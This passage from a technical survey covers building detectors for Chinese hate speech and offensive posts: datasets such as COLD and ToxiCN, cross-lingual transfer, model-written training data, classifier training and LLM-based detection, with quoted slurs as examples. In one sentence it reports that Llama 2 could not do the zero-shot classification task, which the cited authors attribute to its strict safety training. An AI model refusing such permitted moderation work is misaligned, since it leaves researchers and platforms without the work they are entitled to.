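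Their evidence for cultural disagreement about individual posts is thin. They paired similar Korean and Chinese posts that had received opposite labels. In one pair, the writer of the Chinese post asks what is wrong with Black people opposing discrimination, and the writer of the Korean post asks whether racism has disappeared now that America has had a Black president. The writers are making different points, so the labels could differ even if annotators in both countries held the same views.

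*Cultural Compass* supports the idea that the choice of English dataset matters. Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues tested every pairing of nine datasets in eight languages. Korean was again the best source for COLD, but American and British English came second and third, ahead of German, Hindi, Polish, Spanish and Turkish. The labels in these English datasets include insults and profanity, so they are closer to COLD's.

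Zhou, Cabello and colleagues also translated the Chinese and Korean posts into English and repeated the experiment with English models, to separate the effect of language from that of content. The best model trained on the translated Chinese posts reached an F1 of 0.78, a point below the multilingual one, while Korean training data gave 0.66 and English 0.27. Translation therefore seems to preserve most of what a detector needs, and the content and labels of foreign data are a bigger obstacle than its language.

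Foreign data helps most when a builder has very little Chinese data. With up to 50 labelled Chinese posts, starting from the Korean data helped, but the English data hurt. Between 50 and 500, both helped. Beyond 500, the number of posts Deng and colleagues labelled by hand to start COLD, the benefit was small.

The 2026 results are consistent with this. Bokaei and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 4 zero-shot, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.64 on the Chinese posts, compared with 0.59 for Gemma 4 fine-tuned on English. English training data may therefore now be worse than none. Fine-tuning on Korean data scored seven points higher than zero-shot use, although the Korean set was only a third the size of the English one.

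Pooling more languages does not solve the problem. When Bokaei and colleagues trained Gemma 4 on all 14 languages, its score on Chinese fell from 0.86 to 0.84. Training on Korean and Chinese together gave 0.88, but the test set has only 318 Chinese posts, so a two-point difference is about six posts and could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between Korean and English is less likely to be chance.

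Transfer between languages works mainly for explicit prejudice. Bokaei and colleagues looked at individual posts and found that a model trained on Spanish detected crude insults against feminists on Weibo. It missed a post saying that the Yang family ruined the reputation of a Tang emperor, a historical allusion that blames women for a man's downfall. A model trained on Korean did better on such posts. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared cultural references may explain this, but they give no counts.

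### Examples written by language models

Language models can write training examples on request, even about groups for which there is almost nothing to collect from platforms. Lu and colleagues proposed this in 2023 to fill the gap in data on disability. The method also makes large datasets easier to produce. AugCOLD, a Chinese dataset made largely by prompting a model, has about 1.09 million items according to Ren and colleagues, or 29 times as many as COLD.

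The best recent evidence that model-written training data can help is in English. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight language models to write comments about 34 groups and fine-tuned detectors on 67,000 of them. This raised the average F1 of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 across four test sets from 0.71 to 0.78. One of the four test sets is also model-written, so the average partly measures how well the detector handles artificial text.

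Variety seems to be important in generated training data. Zhang and colleagues got more diverse text when they had the models write in the voices of many different kinds of speaker than when they asked for comments directly, and using several models made the data less dependent on one model's style. In an older English dataset, they found that GPT-4's sentences were often formulaic, while another model's contained fragments and leftover prompt text. They warn that a detector may learn these quirks instead of how to recognise hate speech.

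One public Chinese dataset of about 53,600 model-written sentences clearly shows the same risk. It contains both harmful and safe sentences for each keyword, which is a sensible way to handle group names and swearwords because a classifier cannot infer the label from the keyword alone.

Other features can distinguish the harmful sentences from the safe ones. The first 100 sentences use five insults for effeminate men, such as 娘炮 ("sissy"). Most of the harmful ones are abuse shouted at someone, while the safe ones are calm descriptions of a novel, a play or the word itself. A rule that flags every sentence with an exclamation mark would classify 96 of the 100 correctly. Few people would write some of the safe sentences, such as one in which a man calls a cake "sissy" for its delicate texture.

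The safe labels are a bigger problem for implicit prejudice. One sentence labelled safe describes a character in a novel as a thorough 娘男, "girly man", with a cowardly nature. Another says that a man uses a similar word for people who lack manliness. The first repeats a stereotype and would probably count as implicit hate speech under ToxiCN's rules. A detector trained on these pairs could learn that demeaning effeminate men is harmless if the tone is calm.

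Models could also supply the anti-bias speech that COLD's training labels do not identify. *PANDA* (2025) describes a collection of model-written Chinese replies to hate speech and uses a language model to judge their quality. It also reports that the judge model had limitations in Chinese, and that open, properly labelled Chinese hate speech data was scarce. People therefore still need to check generated examples, reading the calm, polite sentences at least as carefully as the abusive ones.

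## Fine-tuning a small classifier

An encoder classifier takes little compute to train once a builder has labelled posts. Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained one on COLD with a single consumer graphics card in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*. The choice of encoder matters less than the labels. Most builders start from the Chinese version of BERT or a close relative such as RoBERTa or MacBERT, which have much the same structure but different pretraining.

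### How COLDetector learns

COLDetector, a 2022 detector by Deng and colleagues, uses BERT and an added layer to estimate the probability that a post is offensive. BERT summarises the post as a list of 768 numbers, E. The added layer multiplies each number by its own weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. This gives a score z = W·E + b, where W is the list of weights. The sigmoid function then converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). With a threshold of 0.5, the post counts as offensive if z is above zero.

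Fine-tuning minimises the average cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an offensive post and −log(1 − p) for an inoffensive one. An offensive post with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with p = 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. The slope of a post's loss with respect to its score z is p − y, where y is the label (1 or 0), so training pushes the second post's score up eight times as hard as the first's. This correction passes back through the linear layer into BERT, which contains nearly all the parameters. In the RoBERTa version that Ren, Zhao and Wang trained, the encoder has 102 million parameters and the final layer has about 1,500.

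A wrong label affects training as strongly as a correct one. Suppose COLD's semi-automatic labelling marked a stereotype as harmless, and the classifier rightly gives it a 0.9 probability of being harmful. The loss is then 2.30, and training moves the classifier toward the wrong answer. In Ren, Zhao and Wang's run, the training loss fell from about 0.7, the level expected from guessing, to nearly zero. The classifier had therefore learned almost every training label, presumably including the wrong ones.

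Pretraining makes a large difference. Ren, Zhao and Wang also used COLD to train three older kinds of classifier that rely on counts of words and short phrases. All three found fewer than one in five offensive posts. They were right about 62 percent of the time, while labelling every test post inoffensive would give 60 percent.

### Accuracy by class

On COLD's 5,323 test posts, the 14,000-word keyword list was right 54 percent of the time, Baidu's commercial filter 63 percent and COLDetector 81 percent. The keyword list therefore did worse than a detector that never flags anything. Deng and colleagues also give the accuracy for each class of post:

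| Class | Posts | Baidu Text Censor | COLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an individual | 288 | 28.5% | 79.5% |
| Attack on a group | 1,819 | 21.4% | 85.5% |
| Anti-bias | 668 | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Other inoffensive | 2,548 | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| All | 5,323 | 63.1% | 81.1% |

COLDetector does worse than a coin toss on anti-bias posts. The overall accuracy barely shows this, because it weights each class by its number of posts:

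(288 × 0.795 + 1,819 × 0.855 + 668 × 0.383 + 2,548 × 0.893) / 5,323 ≈ 0.811

If COLDetector had misjudged every anti-bias post, its overall accuracy would still have been 76 percent. If it had handled them as well as other inoffensive posts, it would have reached 87 percent. (The paper's prose gives 81 percent for other inoffensive posts, but only the 89 percent in its table fits the total.)

COLDetector wrongly flagged 412 anti-bias posts, 60 percent of its false alarms. A platform that removed everything COLDetector flagged would therefore remove many posts that object to prejudice.

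Deng and colleagues found that many of these posts acknowledge a prejudice and then reject it. In a typical one, the writer says that women often face discrimination at work but doesn't think this is right. They suggest that the classifier relies mainly on the first half. That is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done, for example, by removing one half of each post and comparing the scores.

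Baidu's filter flagged 17 percent of anti-bias posts and 21 percent of attacks on groups, so it barely distinguishes the two. It scored 83 percent on anti-bias posts only because it flags few posts of either kind.

### More training data for difficult posts

A year later, several of the same researchers tried to fix these weaknesses in *Enhancing Offensive Language Detection with Data Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They first rechecked COLD's training labels and corrected the noticeable errors, which raised a MacBERT classifier's accuracy on COLD from 81.7 to 82.7 percent.

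They then used distillation, which trains a "student" model to copy the outputs of "teacher" models. They fine-tuned six teachers on different data: the corrected COLD, CDial-Bias, three translated English collections, and all of these together. The teachers assigned a probability to each of the 1.09 million unlabelled texts in AugCOLD. Language models wrote about a quarter of these texts, and most of the others are Weibo posts and film comments from older collections. The student learned to reproduce the teachers' probabilities, which carry more information than yes-or-no labels because a value such as 0.6 also indicates uncertainty. After further training on all the labelled data, the student reached 83.9 percent on COLD.

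Deng, Chen and colleagues also assembled a harder test set of 1,315 posts. The harmless ones include many anti-bias posts, and most of the offensive ones are subtle.

| Training data | Correct on 652 harmless posts | Correct on 663 offensive posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD, original labels | 52% | 67% | 59.5% |
| COLD, corrected labels | 60% | 59% | 59.3% |
| Translated replies to hate speech | 92% | 22% | 56.5% |
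| AugCOLD, then all labelled data | 69% | 58% | 63.5% |

Correcting the labels did not help here. The classifier cleared more harmless posts but missed more offensive ones, much as it would with a higher threshold for calling a post offensive. The teacher trained only on translated replies to hate speech scored very well on harmless posts because it called nearly everything harmless. Distillation gave a small but real improvement of four points. All of that gain came from harmless posts, and the share of subtle offences the classifier caught fell by nine points.

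The test is somewhat unfair to classifiers trained on COLD, since Deng, Chen and colleagues chose some of the posts because COLDetector's predictions on them were uncertain. Even so, a builder who adds anti-bias examples should check that the detector has not simply become less likely to flag posts in general.

Distillation was more useful for moving to a new topic. With 2,000 labelled posts from the sexism dataset SWSR, the student reached 80 percent accuracy on that dataset. An ordinary MacBERT needed all 7,177 training posts to do as well.

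### Putting a lexicon inside the classifier

A word list is a poor detector, but it can give a classifier useful information. Lu and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the lexicon they compiled for ToxiCN. It has 1,032 terms in five categories: sexism, racism, regional bias, anti-LGBTQ terms and general swearwords.

An encoder starts by looking up a list of numbers, or vector, for each character. Lu and colleagues add a second vector to it:

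w′ = w + λt

Here w is the character's ordinary vector, and t is the vector for its lexicon category. Characters in sexist terms share one category vector, characters in racist terms share another, and characters outside any listed term share a "not an insult" vector. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lexicon counts. The encoder processes w′ instead of w.

The post 小仙女的事你少管 tells someone to stay out of the "little fairy's" business. A program finds 小仙女 in the lexicon as a sexist term, so it adds the sexism vector to each of those three characters and the "not an insult" vector to each of the other five. If vectors had only two numbers, with w = (0.2, −0.1) for 仙, t = (0.6, 0.4) for sexism, and λ = 0.5, then w′ = w + λt = (0.5, 0.1).

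The same addition happens when a parent affectionately calls a daughter 小仙女. The lexicon only marks words that can be insults, so the encoder still has to determine from the other characters whether a word is being used as one.

The largest gain was in distinguishing explicit, implicit and reporting posts. The table gives weighted F1 on this task, in percent.

| Model | Without lexicon | With lexicon | Gain |
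|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 48.0 | 53.5 | 5.5 |
| BERT | 55.3 | 55.9 | 0.6 |
| RoBERTa | 55.8 | 56.8 | 1.0 |

BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in both directions, started from fixed word vectors, so "fairy" had the same vector in every sentence. BERT and RoBERTa adjust each vector to its context and probably learned much of the lexicon's content in pretraining. BERT's gain is smaller than the variation between its runs, which was typically about one point. On the simpler question of whether a post is toxic, the lexicon added 2.0 points for BiLSTM and 0.3 each for BERT and RoBERTa.

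Even these gains may be too high, because Lu and colleagues had no separate validation set and chose their best models and settings by their test scores. If ten equally good versions had test scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would score about 0.8 points above the average, which is roughly the gain for BERT and RoBERTa. The lexicon method also has an extra setting to tune, λ, which gives it more chances to score higher by luck.

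Some of the lexicon's implicit insults came from posts later used for testing, which gave it another advantage that it would lack in practice. It would cover fewer of the insults in new posts with new slang.

### Training a classifier to point to its evidence

A moderator who reviews a flagged post, or a user who appeals, may want to know which words triggered the flag. Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, train an encoder classifier to identify them. They start from a standard measure of how much the verdict depends on each character, called saliency:

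sᵢ = ‖eᵢ ⊙ ∂ log P / ∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the vector of character i, and P is the probability the classifier gives the label. The derivative measures how much log P changes when each number in eᵢ changes slightly. ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector.

In an ordinary Chinese classifier, the characters with high saliency tend to be scattered, and single characters often mean little by themselves. ToxiTrace is a training method that concentrates saliency on whole phrases:

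1. The team fine-tunes the encoder on toxic and non-toxic labels in the usual way.
2. A program looks for phrases with high saliency. It starts a phrase where saliency jumps sharply to an above-average value and ends it where a steep fall levels off. It scans the post in both directions and merges the results.
3. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives each toxic post with these phrases as clues and returns a corrected list.
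4. Training continues with extra penalties, which make the verdict depend more on the listed phrases and less on everything else.

The main penalty compares each character i in a listed phrase with each character j outside one:

max(0, gⱼ − gᵢ + 1)

g is the length of the derivative for that character, not multiplied by e. The penalty is zero only when gᵢ exceeds gⱼ by at least 1. For another part of the training, a smaller Gemini model writes two short explanations of each post, one arguing that the post is toxic and one that it is normal. The encoder learns to place each post closer to its own explanations than to opposing ones written for other posts, and the finished classifier runs without Gemini.

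Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,533 toxic posts from a separate dataset, with phrases already marked. They counted a marked phrase as found if the classifier's phrase overlapped it by more than half. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier reached an F1 of 0.52 when they took its most salient 15 percent of characters, and 0.65 when they used their phrase finder. ToxiTrace raised this to 0.78. Gemini itself scored 0.80 but took about an hour and a half, compared with two minutes for ToxiTrace.

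The verdicts improved much less. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 82.7 to 83.8 percent on COLD, or about 60 more posts classified correctly out of 5,323, and from 82.7 to 83.6 percent on ToxiCN. Without the penalties on the derivatives, the F1 for phrases fell back to 0.65, while accuracy on COLD fell by only 0.6 points. The method is therefore mainly useful for explaining verdicts.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the phrases affect the classifier's decision. Masking them lowered its confidence that a post was toxic, more than it did for an ordinary RoBERTa. Masking the same number of random characters raised the classifier's confidence slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the phrases drive the decision, but it does not show that they justify it, because training had made the classifier sensitive to such phrases.

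Some of the reasons wrongly treat the names of groups as harmful. The instructions to Gemini include an example post claiming that Xiamen's many taxi drivers from Henan and Jiangxi are all ruthless. The sample answer lists "Henan people" and "Jiangxi people" as harmful phrases, along with "pretty ruthless". Classifiers already raise false alarms on harmless posts because they depend on group names, and training on such lists will make them depend on those names more.

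Li and colleagues do not report accuracy on anti-bias posts. Their classifier's precision and recall on COLD imply about 570 false alarms, compared with 685 for COLDetector. Even if all the avoided false alarms were anti-bias posts, the new classifier would still flag nearly 300 of the 668 anti-bias posts.

The method also suits open insults better than implicit prejudice. The instructions tell Gemini that every post contains harmful phrases, so it has to pick out some words even when a stereotype depends on the whole sentence and on background knowledge.

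### Slow progress on COLD and large losses elsewhere

Results on COLD have improved little in four years.

| Classifier | Year | Accuracy on COLD's test posts |
|---|---|---|
| COLDetector (BERT) | 2022 | 81.1% |
| MacBERT, corrected labels | 2023 | 82.7% |
| MacBERT, distilled from six teachers | 2023 | 83.9% |
| RoBERTa | 2026 | 82.7% |
| RoBERTa with ToxiTrace | 2026 | 83.8% |

With 5,323 test posts, each figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus one point. Xue, Dou and colleagues (2025) report 84.2 percent in *MMBERT* for an encoder that also processes the sound and shape of the text, but they split COLD differently and used the test set to choose models. The whole improvement since 2022 is less than half of the six points COLDetector would gain if it classified anti-bias posts as accurately as other inoffensive posts.

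Small differences in scores on COLD matter even less when a classifier is used on other data. Ren, Zhao and Wang tested their RoBERTa classifier on 500 comments from each of four platforms, and it did far worse than on COLD. They report 84.2 percent accuracy on COLD, although their counts of 245 missed posts and 731 false alarms imply 81.7 percent. They then trained the classifier further on a few hundred of its errors.

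| Platform | Harmless comments | Accuracy before | Recall before | Accuracy after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 67% | 71% | 34% | 65% | 61% |
| Xiaohongshu | 66% | 65% | 14% | 63% | 49% |
| Tieba | 50% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 73% |
| Zhihu | 54% | 62% | 53% | 68% | 68% |

On Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app from which COLD has no posts, the original classifier was slightly less accurate than one that never flags anything. It missed 144 of 168 offensive comments. Only 24 of the 168 were explicit, so at least 120 of the missed ones were implicit. The classifier also missed two thirds of the offensive comments on Weibo, even though its training data from COLD includes Weibo posts.

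Part of the drop comes from the new labels. Ren, Zhao and Wang rechecked 192 comments where the classifier and the annotators disagreed. They judged the classifier wrong on 59 percent and the label wrong on 19 percent, and called the other 22 percent borderline.

For the further training, they collected 400 comments that the classifier had misclassified, 100 from each platform. It had misclassified some with high confidence and others by a narrow margin. They used 320 for training and the rest for validation. Over five runs, the F1 for offensive comments, averaged over the platforms, rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Training on 320 randomly chosen comments instead lowered it to 0.37.

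The errors also contained a larger share of offensive comments than the random sample, 44 percent against 29 percent, which encourages a classifier to flag more. When Ren, Zhao and Wang matched the two sets in size and share of offensive comments, the classifier scored 0.48 with the errors and 0.41 with the random sample. Difficult examples still helped more, but the gap shrank by more than half.

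The method also requires labelling more than 320 comments, because someone has to label comments to find the classifier's errors. At the classifier's error rate on these platforms, finding 400 errors in a random sample would take about 1,100 labelled comments.

Average accuracy over the four platforms rose by only about one point, and it fell on Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Much of the improvement in recall therefore came from flagging more comments, including harmless ones. Lowering the original classifier's threshold would also have raised recall, without new training labels, but Ren, Zhao and Wang do not report that comparison.

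## Using a large language model as the detector

The simplest way to detect prejudice with a large language model is to give it instructions without examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. Builders can also give the model more help, but this takes more preparation.

| Approach | What it costs | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot instructions | One call to a large model per post | There are few posts to check, or no labelled data |
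| Added definitions or rules | Writing the policy, and a longer prompt for every post | The policy or the jargon is unfamiliar to the model |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | A few labelled posts, and a longer prompt | The answer must follow a format that is hard to describe |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of labelled posts, and computing time for training | Good labels exist and the detector must follow them closely |
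| Distilling a large model into a small one | Running the large model on many texts, then training | There are many posts to check and few human labels |

### Instructions alone

Li and colleagues provide the fairest comparison with encoder classifiers. They tested several large models and an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on COLD and ToxiCN.

| Detector | COLD accuracy | COLD recall | ToxiCN accuracy | ToxiCN recall |
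|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 74% | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 74% | 51% | 65% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, zero-shot | 74% | 59% | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 83% | 87% | 83% | 86% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 83% | 86% | 83% | 84% |

In zero-shot tests on COLD, the large models were eight or nine points less accurate than RoBERTa, mainly because they missed offensive posts. GPT-4o did no better, at 74 percent. After fine-tuning, the large models were about as accurate as RoBERTa, despite having about 80 times as many parameters. They took two to nine minutes on the test sets, while RoBERTa took less than 20 seconds. Llama 2 could not do the zero-shot task, which Li and colleagues attribute to its strict safety training.

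Some of the zero-shot errors reflect labelling rules that the models could not have inferred. ToxiCN counts reports of discrimination and untargeted swearing as toxic, and these make up about 27 percent of its toxic posts. But DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 64 percent of the toxic posts, so even if it missed every post in those two categories, it must also have missed about half of the remaining hate speech.

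Newer models do much better on a newer test. For *VARM-Bench*, Yuan, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 8,000 comments from four Chinese platforms and tested models on 1,600 of them. The model must classify each comment as harmful or not and choose one of seven categories, such as gender or region. It must also identify the target, whether the target is an individual or a group, whether the comment names it openly, and the writer's stance. The "complete record" column shows how often all six answers were right, allowing for small differences in the wording of the target. The other two columns show macro F1.

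| Model | Harmful or not | Category | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | 0.98 | 0.86 | 55% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.87 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with definitions | 0.91 | 0.77 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.88 | 60% |

These high scores are only partly due to better models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.88 zero-shot on VARM-Bench, while the newer Qwen3-8B reached a macro F1 of only 0.72 on COLD. The comments in VARM-Bench are probably easier to judge. Yuan and colleagues kept only comments that make sense on their own, and three people who relabelled 200 of them agreed almost perfectly on which were harmful (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94). A language model also drafted the reference labels before people corrected them, which may have biased the labels toward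 the judgments such models tend to make.

Still, the results suggest progress on anti-bias speech. Yuan and colleagues included 1,440 difficult harmless comments, many of which quote or oppose abuse. A proportional share of these in the test set would be about 288. GPT-5.5 made roughly 40 errors on the whole test set, so even if all of them were on these comments, it would have judged about 86 percent of them correctly. In 2022, COLDetector correctly classified 38 percent of COLD's anti-bias posts. Yuan and colleagues did not test an encoder classifier, so their results do not show whether current large models outperform one.

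A model can also misread a comment but still judge correctly whether it is harmful. When GPT-5.5 was right about whether a comment was harmful, it got at least one other answer wrong 43 percent of the time. Every model made most of its errors on the target. Some of these errors are differences of wording or convention, since people also disagreed about targets and whether they were explicit. But a platform that warns users about attacking a particular group needs to identify the target correctly.

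Yuan and colleagues also checked 300 explanations from zero-shot DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 300 from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.5 judged the explanations first, and people reviewed the doubtful judgments. Only 23 percent of DeepSeek's explanations gave reasons specific to the comment, while the rest mostly restated the answers. Nearly all of Qwen's were specific, but 9 percent contained claims that the comment did not support, compared with 1 percent of DeepSeek's.

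### Definitions and rules

A builder can put the labelling policy into the prompt. One prompt in *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (2025) instructs the model to look for an intention to belittle a specific group, negative stereotypes about a group, or incitement to hostility. It also instructs the model not to count attacks without a group target as hate. That one-sentence rule would settle one of the differences between COLD and ToxiCN, and a similar rule could specify how to treat a victim's account of discrimination.

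Definitions help small models most with naming the kind of prejudice. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, definitions raised the category scores of three small models by 7 to 13 points. On the simpler question of whether a comment was harmful, two of the models gained only about two points, but Llama 3.1 8B gained 19, partly because it gave fewer answers in an unusable format.

*ChineseHarm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of written rules. Its texts come from the internal moderation records of an unnamed platform, one of China's largest social networks. The team started with about 15,000 texts for each of five kinds of violation: gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud and illicit advertising. To get a varied sample, they grouped the texts in each category into 100 clusters of similar meaning and took 20 from each cluster. Professional annotators discarded mislabelled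 texts, and the team kept 1,000 per category.

The sixth category, "non-violation", also has 1,000 texts. They come from Alpaca-Chinese, a collection of answers to instructions that a language model originally wrote in English, although Liu and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as real-world data. Because these texts read very differently from social media posts, the benchmark is a poor test for false alarms on ordinary posts that mention a group or oppose prejudice.

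While checking the texts, the annotators wrote down rules for each category. Whenever a genuine violation matched no existing rule, they added a rule or changed one. Abuse ended up with two:

1. Personal attacks and insults, including those disguised with invented slang, pinyin or sound-alikes.
2. Content that sets people against each other or stigmatises a group, such as by sex, class, region, occupation or clan.

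The second rule doesn't mention race or sexuality. The pornography rules cover vulgar descriptions of women and list words such as 母狗 ("bitch"), so some sexist insults may be labelled as pornography instead. Each text has only one label. One annotator checked each category, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators.

Liu and colleagues tested models with and without the rules in the prompt. They also fine-tuned small models on texts written by GPT-4o, 3,000 per category. For each text, the prompt to GPT-4o specified the kind of writer, the platform, the length and whether to disguise sensitive words. For the fine-tuned models in the table, "with rules" means that this prompt also included the rule the text should break.

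| Model | Abuse F1, no rules | Abuse F1, with rules | Macro F1, no rules | Macro F1, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
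| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

All these models are old by now, but the effect of the rules is still instructive. Across the eight large models in the study, the rules raised macro F1 by about eight points on average and the F1 for abuse by less than one. The gambling rules explain code words that a model may not know, such as "Canada 28", an online betting game, whereas the abuse rules mostly restate what "abuse" means. Rules that explained particular stereotypes might help more with implicit prejudice, but Liu and colleagues did not write any. The abuse scores also provide little evidence of how well the models detect implicit prejudice, because the texts come from moderation records.

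Giving small models the rules directly helped little, and Qwen2.5-3B got worse at detecting abuse. Training them on data that GPT-4o generated from the rules helped much more, although again mostly in the other categories. A BERT model fine-tuned without any human-written posts came within six points of GPT-4o on abuse.

### Finding the target and the argument

In *STATE ToxiCN*, Bai, Yin and colleagues (2025) relabelled 8,029 posts from ToxiCN to test whether a model can identify which group a post attacks and which words attack it, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show. For each claim in a post, the model must return the target and the argument (what the post says about the target), both copied from the post, along with a verdict of hate or non-hate and the group attacked.

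One example is 男同是艾滋高发群体, "Gay men are a high-risk group for AIDS." The model should work out the following:

1. The target is 男同, "gay men".
2. The argument is 艾滋高发群体, "a high-risk group for AIDS".
3. The verdict is hate.
4. The groups are LGBTQ people and "others", here people living with AIDS.

Suppose a model gets everything right except that it also includes 是, "are", in the argument. Under hard matching, the whole answer is wrong. Soft matching accepts the target and the argument if they are similar enough to the reference. In a later competition on the same data, the organisers measured similarity as twice the number of characters that match in order, divided by the total length of the two strings. The reference argument has six characters and the model's has seven, so the similarity is 2 × 6 / (6 + 7) ≈ 0.92. The threshold is 0.5, so the answer counts as correct. If the model had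 listed only LGBTQ people as the group, the answer would be wrong under both hard and soft matching.

This example contains no insult, and a similar sentence might appear in a public health leaflet. The verdict depends on what the writer meant, which may not be clear from one sentence. Annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 on verdicts and 0.61 on where the argument begins and ends.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 6,424 posts and tested them on the other 1,605. They also tested larger models with two labelled examples in the prompt. The table gives F1 for one model of each kind as the task gets harder.

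| Must be correct | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned: hard | Soft | DeepSeek-V3, two examples: hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Argument | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Target and argument | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Both, and verdict | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

F1 scores are much lower for all four parts than for plain classification. On ToxiCN, the source of these posts, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.84 for toxic posts. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reached 0.46 for all four parts with soft matching and 0.24 with hard matching.

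Most of the drop comes from failing to find the right words. When the fine-tuned model found the target and the argument under soft matching, its verdict was right roughly 85 percent of the time (0.52 / 0.61), about as good as a related model's plain classification. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts were right about 80 percent of the time, but it then named the right group in only about three quarters of cases, compared with nearly nine in ten for Llama. Training examples probably help a model learn conventions such as adding "others" for people with AIDS.

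*Penetrating Linguistic Disguises* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models that write out their answers often get the boundaries wrong. The model can instead label pairs of characters in a grid, but these labels can conflict.

Newer large models have not solved this problem. *SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same posts without asking for the group. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's average over eight hard and soft scores from 28 to 38, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 23 to 36. But GPT-4o had averaged 38 with two examples in Bai and colleagues' tests. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 52, and mT5-base, a fine-tuned model with less than a billion parameters, averaged 46. The prompts differed between the studies, but such large gaps suggest that general ability does not replace knowledge of how these annotators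 marked the text.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most builders use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction needs only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The model still writes its answer as text, and training raises the probability of the correct answer given the prompt.

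Fine-tuning seems to help most with text that looks prejudiced but isn't. Yuan and colleagues made four sets of test comments containing words that often appear in abuse, such as names of groups. Fine-tuned small models got the complete record right for 68 percent of the harmful comments, and large zero-shot models did so for 66 percent. On the harmless comments, which included quotations, rebuttals and neutral mentions, the scores were 46 and 35 percent. The fine-tuned models had seen labelled examples of such harmless comments during training, so fine-tuning on data without them can't be expected to help as much.

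More elaborate methods add little to ordinary fine-tuning. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on STATE ToxiCN in which 100 teams submitted valid results. Most of the leading teams fine-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some also combined several of a model's answers by voting, added similar training posts to the prompt, or merged several models. The winner scored 0.25 with hard matching and 0.47 with soft matching, on average about 0.01 higher than Bai and colleagues' simple fine-tuning. The competition used a different split with less training data, so the methods may have helped a little more than this suggests.

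In the competition's first round, test data also leaked into training because some teams had used ToxiCN, which contains the posts that the organisers used for testing. The organisers banned it for the final, and the best overall score fell from 0.39 to 0.36. The team that had won the first round finished seventh in the final. Training on ToxiCN and testing on STATE ToxiCN causes the same leak unless the shared posts are removed first.

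Distillation makes sense when a large model works well but takes too much computation to run on every post. Lyu and colleagues built a detector that splits a post into parts and prompts a model to judge each part from the perspectives of a victim, a moderator and a bystander who knows the local culture. A further step then chooses between the answers. With Qwen3-14B on two consumer graphics cards, the detector took 23 seconds per post, or more than ten hours for 1,605 posts. It raised the average score from 30 to 33. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on the detector's outputs, which averaged 34.

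The small model matched its teacher but scored far below the 52 that Llama 3 8B reached after fine-tuning on human labels. If a builder already has several thousand good labels, training on them directly is likely to work better than copying a large model that was not trained on them.

### Guard models

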